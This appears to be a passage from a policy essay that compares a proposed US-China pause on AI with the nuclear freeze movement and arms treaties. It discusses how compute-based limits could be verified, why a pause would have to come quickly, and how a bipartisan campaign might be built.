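The conservative alternative to a pause resembles Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, more than his treaty. The Free Beacon argues that hackers already use AI to attack governments, so America should stay ahead in finding and fixing weaknesses in its software. Like the shield, this approach offers protection that doesn't depend on trusting a rival. It is also more practical, since AI can already find such weaknesses, while the shield was never built. But fixing software doesn't help if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model.

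The same editorial rejects a treaty on AI because of the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. There were five recognized nuclear powers when that treaty was ratified, and four more countries have built nuclear weapons since. The Free Beacon credits American promises to defend allies, rather than the treaty, with keeping the number low. Even if that is right, only four new nuclear powers have emerged in more than fifty years, and many people who fear the spread of AI would gladly accept a similar result for AI. A pause agreed by the United States and China would also be more like the INF Treaty, which bound two rivals that both wanted a deal.

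The comparison with Reagan is weakest on what the leaders want. Reagan and Gorbachev both badly wanted to cut nuclear weapons, but Trump has shown no comparable wish to limit AI. His reputation for toughness could reassure Republican senators about an agreement with China, but only if he wanted one and Xi accepted it.

### Checking a halt to AI

Forsberg expected violations of a complete freeze to be easy to spot, and data centers seem to offer a similar advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centers and their power supplies are easy to see, and that an agreement could require owners to produce logs of how the centers had been used. An agreement between the United States and China alone could also cover much of the computing power needed for advanced AI, since the two countries controlled more than two-thirds of it by Klyman and Piliero's account.

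It is hard to verify what a data center is being used for. A missile factory makes missiles, but a data center can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions with an old one the next, and it would look the same in a satellite photograph on both days. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so those activities are warning signs. Nuclear inspectors therefore have an easier job than AI inspectors would, since no similar line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI.

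Daley describes an agreement that might deal with this. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. AI companies and data-center operators would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run office would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. Special chips might eventually use cryptography to prove what they had been used for without revealing a company's methods.

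Even this demanding system is meant only to warn each country about what the other is doing while both keep developing AI. A pause would need at least as much checking, and it would give each side a stronger reason to cheat, because a country that secretly trained a model would get ahead of a rival that had stopped.

A limit based on computation would also weaken over time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and researchers halve the computation needed for a given model every year. After three years, a company could train a model that once needed eight times the limit without breaking the rule. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas a ban on new missiles would not have needed such adjustments.

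Daley is mainly concerned that solving one problem with verification can make another worse. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival might also reveal how a company trains its models. If the company hides those details, the rival will still have doubts, which politicians who oppose the agreement can use to demand more access. In early 1963, for example, the Soviets offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear testing and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

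In the United States, those doubts would probably help Republican opponents most, as they did with SALT II and the test ban. A hidden violation might also matter more with AI, because a few hidden warheads would have meant little between such large arsenals, while a single secret training run could matter enormously if it produced a model that gave its owner a lasting lead. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality, and that a country expecting a permanent lead in AI would have no reason to accept monitoring. If rivals usually catch up within months, a monitored agreement looks more attractive to the leading country.

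A ban on new data centers would be the easiest kind of halt to check, since nobody can hide a construction site that large for long. But like SALT I's limit on launchers, it would leave much of the race unrestricted.

### How quickly a pause would have to come

More than seven and a half years passed between Forsberg's Call in April 1980 and the signing of the INF Treaty in December 1987. If Amodei is even roughly right about what swarms of AI agents could do within a year, an AI pause movement that takes as long as the freeze did will be too late.

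Delay could also do more permanent harm with AI. The missiles that arrived in Europe in 1983 could still be destroyed five years later, but a government that acts five years late on AI could not take back models that had been free for anyone to download.

Some results of the freeze campaign came much sooner than the treaty. Reagan proposed strategic arms talks two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. Presidents can also act without a treaty, as George H. W. Bush did in 1991. Trump changed his mind about releasing powerful models in a single summer. A campaign that needs quick results therefore has most to gain from measures that Trump, who is president until January 2029, can take alone.

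### Advice from the freeze

People who admire the freeze usually recommend a single clear demand. A column in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a newspaper in western Massachusetts, where the freeze won its first votes, gives this as the movement's first lesson. The demand should also be mutual. The Free Beacon could call the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez plan "unilateral disarmament" because it would stop construction in the United States before China had agreed to anything. A halt that began only when China joined would remove the objection that matters most to Trump's voters. But each country could then wait indefinitely for the other, so campaigners would also need to ask for something Washington could do at once, such as opening talks.

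Another common recommendation is to find conservative messengers. The freeze had Mark Hatfield, but Reagan's admirers did not look to him for guidance. Religious leaders reached more of them. Sojourners, a progressive Christian magazine, credits religious activists with leading the period's protests, though it goes too far in claiming that the protests forced Reagan to negotiate. An evangelical leader such as Walter Kim or a Trump ally such as Mike Rogers might do more for an AI pause in a Republican district than scientists would.

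The split in Humans First suggests that conservatives may be more effective if they don't have to join a coalition with the left. Since the split, conservative and progressive groups have been able to make separate demands in language their own supporters trust. They don't need to campaign together, as long as some of their demands match. So far, they mostly ask for safety rules rather than a pause.

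The experience of Freeze Voter '84, the freeze activists' political action committee, suggests that a movement should avoid tying itself to one party's candidates. It could still take part in elections by supporting candidates in both parties' primaries, backing a Republican who wants to slow AI over one who doesn't. That would cost money and annoy progressive donors, but it would give Republican politicians a reason, independent of Democratic votes, to support a pause.

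Perhaps the hardest advice for campaigners to follow is to let the president take the credit, as Republicans took it for the nuclear treaties. If Trump agreed with China to limit AI, he would probably say he had beaten the Chinese and proved the activists wrong. Campaigners who care about the result should accept that. They would still have to judge whether the agreement limited anything, because a president can use a movement's language while the companies carry on as before.

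### The case for winning one party

Some campaigners on the left think this caution is a mistake. A real pause would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money, and these campaigners doubt that Republicans or moderate Democrats will ever insist on one. They would rather have one party committed to a pause than two vaguely in favor of safety.

The history of the freeze partly supports this argument. The resolution that won 60 Republican votes in the House in 1983 did not restrain Reagan's weapons program. Activists got more in 1992, when a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers cut off money for nuclear tests. A Democratic president and Congress could similarly pass a law on frontier AI in 2029, which is roughly what Irreplaceable is planning for.

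A cause can still win victories after it becomes partisan, as gun control has. Democratic states have expanded background checks and passed laws that let courts take guns from dangerous people, while many Republican states have made it easier to carry a gun. A similar split would be less useful for AI. A state's background checks can protect its residents to some extent even if its neighbors have none, but a ban on training AI in New York would not protect New Yorkers from a model trained in Texas.

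One-party support would also make an agreement with China difficult, because neither party is likely to have enough senators to approve a treaty alone. Republicans might come to oppose even the modest measures that some of them now support, such as the testing plan that John Thune was working on with Amy Klobuchar. The campaign would then have given up a small but likely gain for a chance at a larger one.

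How much a pause needs support from both parties depends on how long it has to last. Amodei wanted an extra year or two to make models safer, and a law passed by Democrats in 2029 could provide that time even if a Republican president repealed it in 2033. The signers of the call to ban superintelligence wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely. That could take decades, and the ban would have to survive presidents of both parties.
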